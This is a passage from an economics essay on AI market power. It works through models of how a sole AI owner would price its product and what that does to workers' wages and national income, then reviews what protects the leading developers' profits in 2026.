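Reinvesting the profits doesn't always protect an innovator's lead. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. According to *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, EMI put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. Kurz's theory describes the few innovators that entrench themselves, while Nordhaus's average also includes the many that don't.

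### What ended the rents

This ranking is based on how often and how early each cause cut an owner's rents. The middle of the order is uncertain because there are so few cases.

1. Patent expiry did the most. It ended Bell's first monopoly, Edison's lamp patent and Arkwright's hold on spinning, and it stopped Watt's fees for good. It still moves large sums today. McKellar, Frank and Huskamp (2012) estimated that the expiry of patents on 19 drugs between 2005 and 2009 would shift $193 billion to $436 billion to consumers over 10 to 20 years.
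2. Rival designs could cut rents while a patent was still in force. The gob feeder did this to Owens, and Westinghouse's stopper lamp did it to General Electric. An older machine could have the same effect, as Roberts found.
3. Entry by firms selling much the same product was powerful after a patent expired and weak before, as the history of the independent telephone companies shows.
4. Antitrust broke up United Shoe's position, the bottle machine pool and Bell's network, but only after about 20 to 70 years. It could also backfire, as the 1911 order against General Electric did.
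5. Court defeat did the least. Arkwright lost his carding patent in 1785, but the courts upheld the main patents of Watt, Bell, Edison and General Electric.

If we ranked the forces that wear away innovators' gains by how long the rents had already lasted, antitrust would come first. Patent expiry and rival designs did little against Bell's network or United Shoe Machinery's leases, and both companies kept their positions until the government forced a change.

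## How much could a sole AI owner charge for doing a worker's job?

No employer would pay more than $60,000 a year for an AI system that does a $60,000 job. Owners of earlier machines faced a similar limit, but their sales hardly changed it, because each machine replaced too few people to affect wages in general. A sole owner of AI that replaced millions of people would push down the wages its product competes with, which would lower the highest price it could charge.

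### How the price limit falls

Suppose a country has 40 million workers who can do one another's jobs and each earn $60,000 a year. AI can take over 10 million of the jobs but not the other 30 million, which include caring for old people. Displaced workers look for work of the kinds AI can't do. Employers there already have people doing the most valuable tasks, so they will hire more only at lower pay. Assume that pay falls by about 5% when the number of workers in those jobs rises by 10%.

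Once firms have replaced all 10 million workers, the remaining jobs have to absorb a third more people, and pay drops to about $52,000. A firm paying $59,900 for the AI would then save money by hiring people instead, so the owner can keep every firm as a customer only by charging less than $52,000. If it charged $56,000, firms would stop switching after about 4.4 million jobs, because pay would have fallen to $56,000 too. With running costs of $6,000 a job, as before, the owner would earn $222 billion a year at $56,000 and $460 billion at just under $52,000.

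| Jobs the AI can do, out of 40 million | Wage afterwards, which is also the price limit | Owner's rent per job | Owner's total rents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $59,200 | $53,200 | $53 billion |
| 10 million | $52,000 | $46,000 | $460 billion |
| 20 million | $42,400 | $36,400 | $729 billion |
| 25 million | $36,700 | $30,700 | $769 billion |
| 30 million | $30,000 | $24,000 | $720 billion |

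In this example, an AI that can do 30 million jobs earns its owner less than one that can do 25 million, because the displaced workers have so few other jobs to move to. The figures depend on how pay is assumed to respond, and on the assumption that the number of automated jobs stays fixed even as the price falls.

The limit would fall less if many displaced people retired or stopped looking for work instead of accepting lower pay. It would also be higher if firms found it expensive to go back to human workers. An insurer that closed its claims department years ago would have to recruit and train a new one. If that added $8,000 a year to the cost of each job, the limit would return to $60,000. Athey and Scott Morton raise the same worry about whole countries, which have less power to bargain over the AI's price once they have lost the ability to do the work themselves.

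### Athey and Scott Morton's model

Athey and Scott Morton built the moving limit into a model of a whole economy. In the model, a country buys AI from a single foreign owner and has two sectors that sell only to people at home. In the adopting sector, many firms each sell their own version of a product. They can make it the old way, with skilled and unskilled workers, or with AI and some skilled workers but no unskilled ones, so every displaced unskilled worker has to find a job in the rest of the economy.

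Each firm in the adopting sector sets its price a fixed percentage above its unit cost, the cost of producing one more unit. This markup has to cover a yearly licence, which the government charges for, distributing the money to households. New firms enter until the markup just covers their fixed charges. Suppose shoppers spend $900 million on the sector's products and $300 million of that is markup. If the only fixed charge is a $1 million licence, the sector has room for 300 firms.

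The owner can charge in two ways. A usage fee applies to each unit a firm produces, and an access fee is a fixed sum that each firm pays to use the AI at all. An access fee of $1 million would double each firm's fixed charges and leave room for only 150 firms. AI developers can combine the two kinds of fee. A flat subscription plus a price per token (the small chunk of text by which they measure use) is one of several schemes that can be optimal, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*

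The model contains no estimates from data, so the calculations below use assumed numbers. The country is the same as before, but its 40 million workers are now the unskilled ones, and 10 million of them work in the adopting sector. Households spend a fifth of their income on that sector. In the rest of the economy, skilled workers earn as much in total as unskilled ones. For simplicity, the AI needs no skilled workers. The model also has an accounting gap, because a country that sells nothing abroad has no way to pay for imported AI. The calculations close this gap by assuming that the owner spends its fees on goods from the rest of the economy.

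### How far firms will go along

Athey and Scott Morton find the highest fees the owner can charge by asking when a single firm would go back to human workers while all its rivals keep using AI. That firm would pay the lower wage that resulted from everyone else's switch to AI. If there is no access fee, the firm stays with AI as long as the usage fee, plus the cost of any skilled labor the AI needs, is no higher than the cost of doing the job the old way. In the example, this limit is the same $52,000.

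An access fee lowers the maximum usage fee the owner can charge. A firm that goes back to human workers stops paying the access fee, so firms will stay with AI only if it makes them enough extra profit to cover it. That profit comes from having lower unit costs than a firm using people, which lets them charge less and sell more. The cost advantage they need depends on how readily shoppers switch between firms, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 3, a firm's gross profit grows with the square of its cost advantage. If the access fee equals the licence, a firm using AI has to earn twice the gross profit of a firm using people, so its unit cost has to be about 29% lower. The highest usage fee then falls from $52,000 to about $36,700.

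In general:

highest usage fee = cost of the old way at the new wage × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − cost of the skilled labor the AI needs

F is the licence and φ is the access fee. Athey and Scott Morton call the line of possible combinations of the two the adoption frontier. The owner can move along it by charging more for access and less for use, or the reverse, but beyond the frontier AI is no longer profitable for every firm.

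### Why the owner usually charges the limit

Households in the model spend a fixed share of their income on the adopting sector, whatever its prices. If the AI is a firm's only running cost and the usage fee doubles, prices double and households buy half as much, so the owner receives the same revenue for half the work. If the AI also needs $4,000 of skilled labor per job, a higher fee raises the owner's share of firms' spending on running costs, from 71% at a usage fee of $10,000 to 92% at $48,000.

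High fees also reduce the country's income, so households spend less on everything. Athey and Scott Morton find that the owner charges less than the limit only if this effect is strong. It is strongest when skilled and unskilled workers can't easily replace each other in the rest of the economy, and it matters more when the adopting sector is large.

In the standard theory of a monopolist that charges an access fee and a usage fee, the number of customers is fixed. The seller keeps the usage fee low to encourage use and takes its profit through the access fee. A sole AI owner's access fee drives away firms, which also hurts the owner, so the owner typically uses both fees.

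Whether the owner charges the limit depends heavily on how demand responds to price. Lehr and Restrepo assume a much stronger response, in which a 1% fall in the price of a type of work raises the amount people buy by about 3%. If this held for an AI that costs $6,000 to run, the most profitable price under their formula would be about $9,000, far below the limit. But people would then buy about 300 times as much of the work as before, which is hard to believe for insurance claims or tax returns. Demand for some kinds of work, such as software, might grow a great deal, and an owner that could set a different price for each kind would charge less for those.

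### What the country gains or loses

Athey and Scott Morton measure welfare by the country's real income, and they split the change into three parts:

real income with AI ÷ real income without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without AI)^(1 + α ÷ (σ − 1))

Here α is the share of income that households spend on the adopting sector. In the example, the three powers are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.1.

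- **Unit cost.** Cheaper production lowers prices, but only on the fifth of spending that goes to the adopting sector.
- **Variety.** An access fee leaves room for fewer firms, so shoppers have fewer versions of the product to choose from. Without an access fee, this part equals 1 and has no effect.
- **Income.** This is what residents earn, which leaves out the fees paid to the foreign owner. It counts slightly more than one for one, because higher incomes also support more firms.

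Suppose the owner charges an access fee equal to the licence and a usage fee of $36,700. Lower unit costs raise real income by about 10%, but the loss of variety lowers it by about 7% and lower income lowers it by another 5%, leaving the country about 2% poorer than without AI. Each firm adopted the AI because it was better off doing so given what its rivals did, but no firm took into account the fall in wages or the money leaving the country.

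At every point on the frontier, the unit cost and variety parts multiply to the same number. In the example, they are together worth about 3%, the same as shoppers would gain if firms employed people at the new wage of $52,000. So shoppers benefit only from the fall in other people's wages, and the owner takes the rest of the saving.

### Double harm

Workers in this country can lose when AI arrives and again when it becomes more expensive, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". The table shows what happens in the example if the owner charges only a usage fee.

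| Yearly price of the AI per job | Unskilled workers' real wage, compared with no AI | The country's real income, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 (cost) | +37% | +57% |
| $10,000 | +24% | +41% |
| $24,000 | +4% | +19% |
| $35,000 | −4% | +10% |
| Just under $52,000 | −11% | +2% |

In every row the wage has dropped from $60,000 to $52,000, but the prices of the things workers buy differ. When the AI costs $6,000, the adopting sector's prices fall so much that workers are much better off despite their lower pay. They break even when the AI costs about $29,000. If the AI arrives at $35,000 and the owner later raises the price to nearly $52,000, workers first lose 4% and then a further 7 percentage points. The 30 million people whose jobs the AI can't do lose just as much as the 10 million it replaced, because they all compete for the same jobs. Skilled workers gain about 19% even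 at the highest price, because each of them now has more people to work with.

In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, no firm goes back to human workers until the price of AI reaches the limit, so a price rise below the limit makes goods more expensive without bringing back any jobs. This contradicts the usual view that a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces because firms respond by hiring some people back. That view is one argument for taxing robots.

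Double harm is not certain even in their model. When the AI needs some skilled workers, a higher usage fee shrinks the adopting sector, and its skilled workers move to the rest of the economy. This makes unskilled workers there more productive and raises their pay. Higher prices usually outweigh the raise, and always do if the two kinds of worker can easily replace each other. If the two kinds must work in fixed proportions, as a surgeon and a team of porters might, unskilled workers can gain overall. The harm is also less likely if households spend little on the adopting sector.

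### Capping one fee

A government might try to lower the price of the AI by capping the usage fee. In the model, the owner can then raise the access fee, because each firm keeps some of the saving from the lower usage fee and can pay more for access. The table shows four points on the adoption frontier.

| Access fee | Highest usage fee per job | Firms remaining, out of every 100 before AI | Owner's yearly profit | The country's real income |
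|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $52,000 | 99 | $525 billion | +2% |
| Equal to the licence | $36,700 | 48 | $623 billion | −2% |
| 3 times the licence | $26,000 | 23 | $645 billion | −4% |
| 15 times the licence | $13,000 | 6 | $561 billion | −5% |

Without regulation, the owner would choose something close to the third row. If the government capped the usage fee at $13,000, half the owner's preferred level, the owner would raise the access fee to 15 times the licence. It would lose only 13% of its profit, and the country would be slightly worse off than before the cap.

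Banning the access fee would work better in this example. The owner would raise the usage fee to the limit and lose 19% of its profit, and the country would be 2% better off than without AI. But workers would still be 11% worse off. The government has to control both fees to get most of the gains. Capping the usage fee at $10,000 and banning the access fee would raise the country's real income by 41%. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulating only one fee doesn't guarantee any improvement.

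Access fees do harm in these figures because the fixed cost is assumed to be a licence fee that goes to households, who lose that money when firms close. If the fixed cost were office space and equipment instead, a firm that closed would free them for other uses, and the country would do equally well at every point on the frontier. Capping the usage fee alone would then neither help nor hurt the country.

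### If the profits stay at home

The assumption that the owner is foreign matters most to the country as a whole. If residents instead own the AI and charge just under $52,000 with no access fee, the country's real income is 18% higher than without AI, compared with 2% higher under foreign ownership. But the real wage of unskilled workers is still about 10% lower than without AI, compared with 11% lower under foreign ownership. The profits count as national income but go to shareholders. Workers do slightly better than under foreign ownership only because richer households support a few more firms.

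The finding that a country can become poorer is much weaker for a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, but the finding that workers can lose hardly changes. Athey and Scott Morton argue that their model is also a useful approximation when the owner is domestic but its profits don't circulate widely. That is reasonable for workers' incomes but misleading for total income, because a government can tax a domestic owner's profits and share them out.

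What the country sells abroad also matters. In a simpler version of the model, where both sectors sell at fixed world prices, cheaper AI always raises national income. Athey and Scott Morton doubt that world prices would stay fixed, because the price of exports such as call center work would fall if every country adopted the AI.

### If people and AI work side by side

In many jobs firms could use AI for some of the work and people for the rest. Lehr and Restrepo model this case, assuming buyers can't tell AI output from human work. The AI's price and the worker's wage are therefore always equal, and the owner lowers both by selling more. If the AI costs $30,000, half the old wage in the example, the owner at first charges about $39,600, or 32% above cost. As workers, its only competitors, leave the occupation at 4% a year, the owner gradually raises its price to $45,000, or 50% above cost.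 In Athey and Scott Morton's model, by contrast, departing workers lower the limit on the owner's price by crowding into other jobs.

The second half of double harm mostly disappears in this case, because a higher AI price raises the wage of the people still doing the job. They gain as workers, though they lose something as shoppers. But Athey and Scott Morton show that double harm can occur without all-or-nothing adoption across the sector. In the simpler version with world prices, AI at a moderate price replaces mainly unskilled workers. Very cheap AI also replaces most of the skilled workers, and the few jobs left in the industry are again mostly unskilled. Raising the AI price then shrinks an industry that relies on unskilled workers, which lowers their wage. This result is much weaker, because it holds only within a narrow range of prices and requires a particular mix of production methods.

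### If there is more than one supplier

The adoption frontier matters only when the owner faces little competition from other AI suppliers. If several firms sold equally good AI and competed on price, the usage fee would fall to the $6,000 cost, and any firm that charged for access would lose its customers. Workers and the country would then both gain, as in the top row of the double harm table.

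A few suppliers might compete less fiercely. Lehr and Restrepo consider identical firms that each decide how much to supply and then accept the market price. Under their formula, an AI that costs $30,000 to supply would sell in the long run for $45,000 with one firm, $36,000 with two and about $32,100 with five. The second supplier removes 60% of the markup, and the next three remove nearly two thirds of the rest. If the suppliers agreed on prices, as General Electric did with other lamp makers, they could charge as much as a sole owner.

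A country can also face a single seller when the world has several. Athey and Scott Morton point out that some developers may not invest in adapting their products for small countries or selling them there. If only one does, it could charge close to the limit.

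## Would displaced workers fare better with one AI owner or many?

If employers hire people again when AI gets more expensive, displaced workers would earn more with one AI owner than with many, because a sole owner would charge a higher price. But the economy as a whole would produce less. The economists Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik model this trade-off in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* and find that a government willing to tax the winners could make all workers better off under competition.

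### Three kinds of worker

Jackson and Kanik sort workers by how their jobs relate to AI, whatever their level of skill:

- Replaceable workers, such as customer service agents, translators and routine coders, do work that AI can do equally well. Some of them can also help to make AI, for example by testing it.
- Builders, such as machine learning engineers, make AI, but other industries want to hire them too.
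- Everyone else, such as nurses, teachers and managers, neither competes with AI nor makes it.

Suppose first that many firms sell AI at cost. As long as employers use both AI and people for the same work, the two must cost the same, so replaceable workers' pay falls with the price of AI. Pay for people who build AI rises faster than total output, because AI firms bid for them and other industries have to match the offers. Everyone else's pay rises exactly in line with output, under the simplifying assumption that employers always spend the same share of their budget on each kind of work.

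### When displacement starts and ends

AI starts to displace workers once it costs less to make than they cost to hire. Under competition, displacement starts and finishes at these levels of AI productivity:

start = r^c ÷ k

finish = start × ((b + s × c) ÷ (b × (1 − c)))^c

Here c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and replaceable workers account for the rest. Builders earned r times as much as replaceable workers before AI. Other industries spend a share s of their budget on replaceable work (whether people or AI do it) and a share b on builders. The letter k stands for c^c × (1 − c)^(1 − c).

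Suppose an economy consists of equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers. Before AI, both earn $60,000, and other industries spend the same amount on each group. Each group also accounts for half the cost of making AI. Displacement then starts at a productivity of 2, when one builder and one replaceable worker can make enough AI in a year to do two replaceable workers' jobs, so AI just breaks even. At about 3.5, all the replaceable workers have left their old jobs to help make AI.

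By then their pay has dropped to about $34,600. It then rises with output and returns to $60,000 when productivity reaches about 10.4.

The recovery depends on AI firms still needing these workers. Jackson and Kanik also consider AI that can do the replaceable workers' share of making AI. In that case, displacement never finishes and the workers' pay keeps falling. At a productivity of 10.4, they would earn about $11,500 instead of $60,000.

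A sole owner starts displacing workers at the same point as competing firms, because an owner with no sales yet has nothing to lose by making the first one. After that, it displaces them more slowly. In the example where both groups make AI, competing firms would have drawn about 63% of replaceable workers out of their old jobs at a productivity of 3, and a sole owner about 31%. A sole owner would finish drawing these workers out at a productivity of about 4.6, instead of 3.5 under competition.

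### What a sole owner changes

The effect on pay is easiest to see if only builders make AI. A productivity of 4 then means that one builder can make enough AI to do four replaceable workers' jobs. Displacement starts at a productivity of 1 and is never complete, because replaceable workers can't move into making AI and have to accept lower pay in their current jobs. The table gives yearly amounts for one replaceable worker and one builder together. Jackson and Kanik solve the sole owner's case by simulation, and the table's figures come from solving their equations for this example.

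| AI productivity | Who sells AI | Replaceable worker's pay | Builder's pay | Owner's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Nobody | $60,000 | $60,000 | none | $120,000 |
| 2 | Many firms | $42,400 | $84,900 | none | $127,300 |
| 2 | One owner | $50,300 | $71,500 | $3,600 | $125,400 |
| 4 | Many firms | $30,000 | $120,000 | none | $150,000 |
| 4 | One owner | $41,600 | $86,500 | $14,200 | $142,300 |
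| 9 | Many firms | $20,000 | $180,000 | none | $200,000 |
| 9 | One owner | $32,200 | $111,700 | $35,300 | $179,200 |

At a productivity of 4, the sole owner charges $41,600 for AI that costs about $21,600 to make, and sells less than half as much as competing firms would. Replaceable workers earn $11,600 more than they would under competition. Because the economy has only one kind of consumer good, these amounts already reflect purchasing power.

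Under a sole owner, builders lose more than replaceable workers gain. The owner is the only AI firm hiring builders, so it can hold their pay down by hiring fewer of them. Builders earn about twice as much as replaceable workers, instead of four times as much under competition. The two groups' combined pay is $7,700 lower than under competition, and the gap widens to $20,800 at a productivity of 9.

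Jackson and Kanik leave nurses and teachers out of their analysis of monopoly and taxes because these workers' pay follows output, so they too would earn less under a sole owner.

### Can a tax on profits pay for the losses?

Under competition the owners earn no rents, so the money for compensation has to come from builders. At a productivity of 4, a 25% tax on builders' pay would raise $30,000, enough to bring a replaceable worker back to $60,000 and leave the builder with $90,000. Both would be better off than under an untaxed sole owner, where the replaceable worker earns $41,600 and the builder earns $86,500.

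The required tax peaks at 25% in this example and falls to about 22% at a productivity of 9, because by then builders' pay grows faster than the others' losses. To split the gains equally, a government would have to keep raising the tax, from 37.5% at a productivity of 4 to about 44% at 9.

Under a sole owner, the obvious thing to tax is profit. At first there is far too little of it.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's yearly loss under a sole owner | Owner's profit per replaceable worker |
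|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1,400 | $70 |
| 2 | $9,700 | $3,600 |
| 4 | $18,400 | $14,200 |
| 5.9 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| 9 | $27,800 | $35,300 |

The owner's profit is its margin on each unit of AI times the number of units it sells. Both start near zero, so the profit is tiny at first. But a fall in the price of AI cuts the pay of every replaceable worker at once, including those whose employers have bought no AI. Until productivity reaches about 5.9, the government has to tax builders as well as the owner's profit to cover the workers' loss. After that, a profit tax can cover all of it.

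A tax on builders alone could fully compensate replaceable workers at every stage, because total wages keep rising even when a sole owner holds back AI. At a productivity of 4, builders have gained $26,500 each and replaceable workers have lost $18,400. But builders would keep much more if the government also taxed the owner's profits. If it brought replaceable workers back to $60,000, a builder would keep about $68,100 with no profit tax, $75,200 with a 50% profit tax and $90,000 under competition.

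A profit tax below 100% doesn't change the owner's price, because the price that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. The tax therefore redistributes profits but doesn't recover the lost output. To recover that output, the government would have to cap the price of AI at the competitive level. Jackson and Kanik suggest that a 100% tax would work equally well, but this assumes that an owner who keeps no profit at any price would choose the competitive one.

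These taxes would be harder to carry out than the model implies, because it assumes that people work the same amount however heavily they are taxed and that nobody can leave. In practice, an engineer facing an extra 25% tax might move abroad. The builders in the model also represent every scarce input to AI. Jackson and Kanik point out that if chips, electricity, land or data are scarce, their owners will collect some of the gains and should pay some of the tax.

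Retraining would help the people who retrain, but under competition, once displacement has started, it wouldn't raise pay for those who remain replaceable. People who retrain as AI builders make more AI instead of lowering each other's pay, and the extra AI offsets the drop in the number of replaceable workers. In the example, pay for both builders and replaceable workers stays the same however many people retrain.

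### How a socially minded owner would price AI

Some AI developers say they want to benefit humanity as well as earn profits. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what price such a firm should charge if it were the only seller of an AI that replaces people in some occupation. A pure profit maximizer follows a standard rule: the gap between price and cost, as a share of the price, equals 1 ÷ ε. Here ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that reflects the firm's aims:

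(price − cost) ÷ price = M ÷ ε

M starts at 1. Concern for total welfare lowers it, because a lower price lets more people use the AI, while concern for job stability raises it, because cheap AI cuts workers' pay. Concern about inequality can move it either way, depending on whether the AI competes with poor or rich households.

In the earlier example, an AI costs $30,000 a year to run, and a profit maximizer would sell it for $45,000 once the workers who compete with it have left the occupation. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for everyone has an M of 0.5. With ε at 3, it would end up charging $36,000.

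Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming in each that AI can do the job at half the worker's cost. The table gives the price as a percentage above cost. The 39% comes from applying their formula to a worker earning the average wage.

| Who sets the price, and what they care about | At the start | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Firm: profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
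| Firm: profit, total welfare and inequality | 14% to 15% | 20% |
| Firm: profit and job stability | About 39% | 50% |
| Firm: all four | 33% in low-paid jobs, 15% in high-paid jobs | 20% |
| Government: total welfare, inequality and job stability | 7% in low-paid jobs, under 1% in high-paid jobs | 0% |

The concern for job stability fades as workers leave the occupation, which half of them do within about 17 years. It also matters less when AI is cheaper. When AI costs a fifth as much as the worker, a firm that cares about job stability charges almost the same price as one that cares only about profit, because the benefits of a lower price grow with the amount of AI people use, while the harm to workers does not.

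Concern about inequality barely affects the firm's price, because not all low-paid workers live in poor households and many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose to AI. The average American cashier's household, for example, is at the 42nd percentile of income. Even with ten times as much concern for poorer households as the American tax system implies, the firm would add only about one percentage point to its price in low-paid occupations.

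The result depends heavily on Lehr and Restrepo's assumption that demand responds strongly to price. If the old wage was $60,000 and the profit-maximizing owner charges $39,600, people buy about three and a half times as much of the work as before. Cutting the price by another $1 then saves buyers about $3.50 for every $1 a remaining worker loses. If demand hardly responded, as may be true of tax returns, the same cut would mostly move money from the owner and the workers to the buyers, and the case for a low price would depend on who needed the money most.

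Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should avoid using its market power, except perhaps in the first years. They also argue against taxing AI to protect workers, because a monopolist's high price already protects them, at consumers' expense. This argument is much weaker when many firms compete. They would sell near cost, so the 7% that the government wants to add to the price of AI in low-paid jobs would have to come from a tax.

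Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses. The paper cites the social commitments of two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. AI developers would welcome its argument against AI taxes, but it also recommends that a monopolist give up more than half its usual markup. The paper's assumptions about demand and about how much the firm values each aim are a better reason for caution than Restrepo's affiliation.

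### Why high prices help workers in some models and hurt them in others

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a higher AI price can harm displaced workers a second time, while in the models of Jackson and Kanik and of Lehr and Restrepo, it raises their pay. The difference is partly about whether a higher price brings jobs back. Athey and Scott Morton's firms use AI for everything it can do until its price reaches a limit, so a rise that stays below that limit brings back no jobs. In the other two models, employers use people and AI side by side, so any price rise immediately makes people more attractive to hire.

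Some firms divide work between AI and people, while others replace whole departments. A call center that gives easy calls to AI and hard ones to people can adjust the split when the price of AI changes. An insurer that has closed its claims department can't easily move that work back to people.

The models also differ on whether displaced workers can move to jobs that AI can't do. In the previous section's example, 30 million such jobs kept pay at $52,000 even when AI was very cheap, so cheap AI left workers better off. In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI can do all the work that replaceable workers do outside the AI industry, so competition among AI firms pushes these workers' pay down along with the price of AI.

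Who receives the profits matters most for the country as a whole. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the AI owner is foreign, so all its fees leave the country. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the owner and builders live in the country, so the government can tax them. If the owner lived abroad but still employed local builders, only the profit would leave. At a productivity of 4, residents would then earn $128,100 for each pair of workers, up from $120,000 before AI. Replaceable workers would still lose $18,400 each, and the government would have to raise the money to compensate them from builders instead of the owner.

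## What protects AI developers' profits today?

At least three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell AI models of about equal ability, so no company today is the sole owner described in the economic models. None of the three relies on a patent to keep the others out. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook Google even though it had plenty of money and its own giant data centers.

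### What stands in for a patent

Secrecy is the closest thing AI developers have to a patent. A developer keeps a model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Unlike a patent, secrecy doesn't expire, but it gives the developer no right to stop a rival who works out the same thing independently. Christian Catalini, who studies the economics of innovation at MIT, considers AI models hard to protect and easy to learn from. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, add that the leading developers have adopted each big improvement in training at almost the same time.

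The cost of training keeps small firms away from the top of the market. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, its best model of 2023. A company that can't raise that much can still train a model slightly behind the most advanced ones for far less. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model that outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that taught DeepSeek how to do it. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's training for about $5 million.

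Computing is a harder barrier for rivals to get around, because every request uses some. The big developers reserve data centers years ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. A firm without such contracts has to rent at short notice, which costs much more. But the contracts also bind the developer. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's contracts and found that the company can't cancel 70% of that, even if it has too few customers.

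The last protection is lock-in, meaning anything that makes it expensive for a customer to leave. It is weak for a customer that only buys access to a model, since cheap software can now send the same request to any developer. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning its customers of a year ago now spend about nine times as much. This mostly shows how fast companies are adopting AI rather than how loyal they are, since a customer can increase its spending ninefold with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

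### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, gave outsiders their first full look at the company's finances. A November amendment added third-quarter results. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but it shares some figures with investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that its revenue rose by nearly 50% to that amount, and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) gives its operating losses. An operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running a business exceeds its revenue, before interest and tax.

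| Developer and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Anthropic, April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI, April to June | About $6.7 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion |
| OpenAI, July to September | $10 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

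Anthropic's first-quarter figures and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue are calculated from the reported totals and growth rates. OpenAI's losses are adjusted figures, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so the two companies' results aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is wide. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter to take in $10 billion.

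Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. In the last quarter of 2025, each dollar it spent on computing brought in less than 70 cents of revenue. That rose to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third, when computing took 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

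Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, excluding one charge and the shares it gives employees as pay. But those shares are a cost to the other shareholders. By the ordinary measure of profit, the company lost about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it has yet to earn a normal return, let alone rents.

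A developer can report losses like these even if its current model more than repays its own training, because it spends the income from that model on the next one. Investors expect large profits later. Late in 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A 10% yearly return on that would be $140 billion, about 14 times Anthropic's annualized adjusted profit for the third quarter. Investors had similar hopes during the dot-com boom, but Nordhaus's estimates did not support them.

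The suppliers of chips and computing have already earned large profits. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, reported an operating profit of $36 billion on sales of $57 billion. That profit was more than twice Anthropic's revenue a year later. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing, made $11.4 billion on sales of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion each, so they can gain from its success as both suppliers and shareholders.

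### A lead of a few months

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer can't charge much for an ability that such a model already has. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek regularly release open-weight models that Goldstein and Salib estimate are about six months behind the best closed models, whose parameters stay secret.

An American patent in United Shoe Machinery's time lasted 17 years. An owner that kept nearly all of the $54,000 annual saving on a $60,000 job for that long would collect about $918,000. A six-month monopoly would bring in $27,000, or half that if the lag shrank to three months. Even these smaller sums are too high, because the closed developers compete with each other throughout and few companies could reorganize a claims department around a new model that quickly. As with electric motors, much of the demand may arrive after the owner has lost exclusive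 control.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's AI Index report for 2025 tracked models that scored about as well on a general knowledge test as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Their price per million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Goldstein and Salib give a newer example from the top of the market. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model, and in August 2025 it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. They date the higher price to January 2025, but OpenAI only began selling o3 that April, so the eightfold drop took about four months. Token prices can exaggerate how much cheaper a finished job has become, because newer models often use more tokens per problem.

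A developer that keeps releasing better models can renew its lead indefinitely. The value of this lead depends on how fast costs are falling. Suppose the leader's AI does the $60,000 job for $6,000 a year, and its rivals can now do the job for what the leader spent on it some months ago. The leader can then charge up to its rivals' cost. The table shows how much of the $54,000 saving it could keep.

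| How far rivals trail | Costs halve every eight months | Costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3% | 9% |
| Six months | 8% | 24% |

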